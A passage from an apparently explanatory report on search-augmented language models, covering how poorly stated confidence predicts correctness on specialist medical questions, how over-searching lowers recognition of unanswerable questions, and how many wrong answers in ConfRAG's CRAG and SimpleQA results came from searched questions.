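| MedXpertQA (specialist) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.51 |

Repeated sampling did not solve the problem, because the model tended to give the same wrong answer each time. Guessing may explain part of the result, since the specialist questions had ten options. If the model guessed whenever it did not know, nearly two-thirds of its right answers were luck, which no confidence score could identify. But five newer models that answered 31% to 58% of these questions correctly still had AUROCs of only 0.41 to 0.61 with stated confidence. A threshold that works on exam questions may therefore be useless for specialist ones. The researchers recommend searching by default unless developers have tested the model's confidence on the kind of question it will face.

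But more searching can make a model worse at recognising unanswerable questions. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), o4-mini recognised 52.3% of them without search but only 46.3% when it could make up to 19 searches.

Even when a system searches at the right time, the results may be wrong or irrelevant, or the model may misread them. ConfRAG's final answers were wrong on 23.5% of CRAG questions. The trained model's confident errors account for about 4 of those points, which leaves about 19 from questions that went to search. On SimpleQA, 11.5% of final answers were wrong, and confident errors account for about 2 of those points. In both tests, most of the wrong answers came from questions on which the system had searched.
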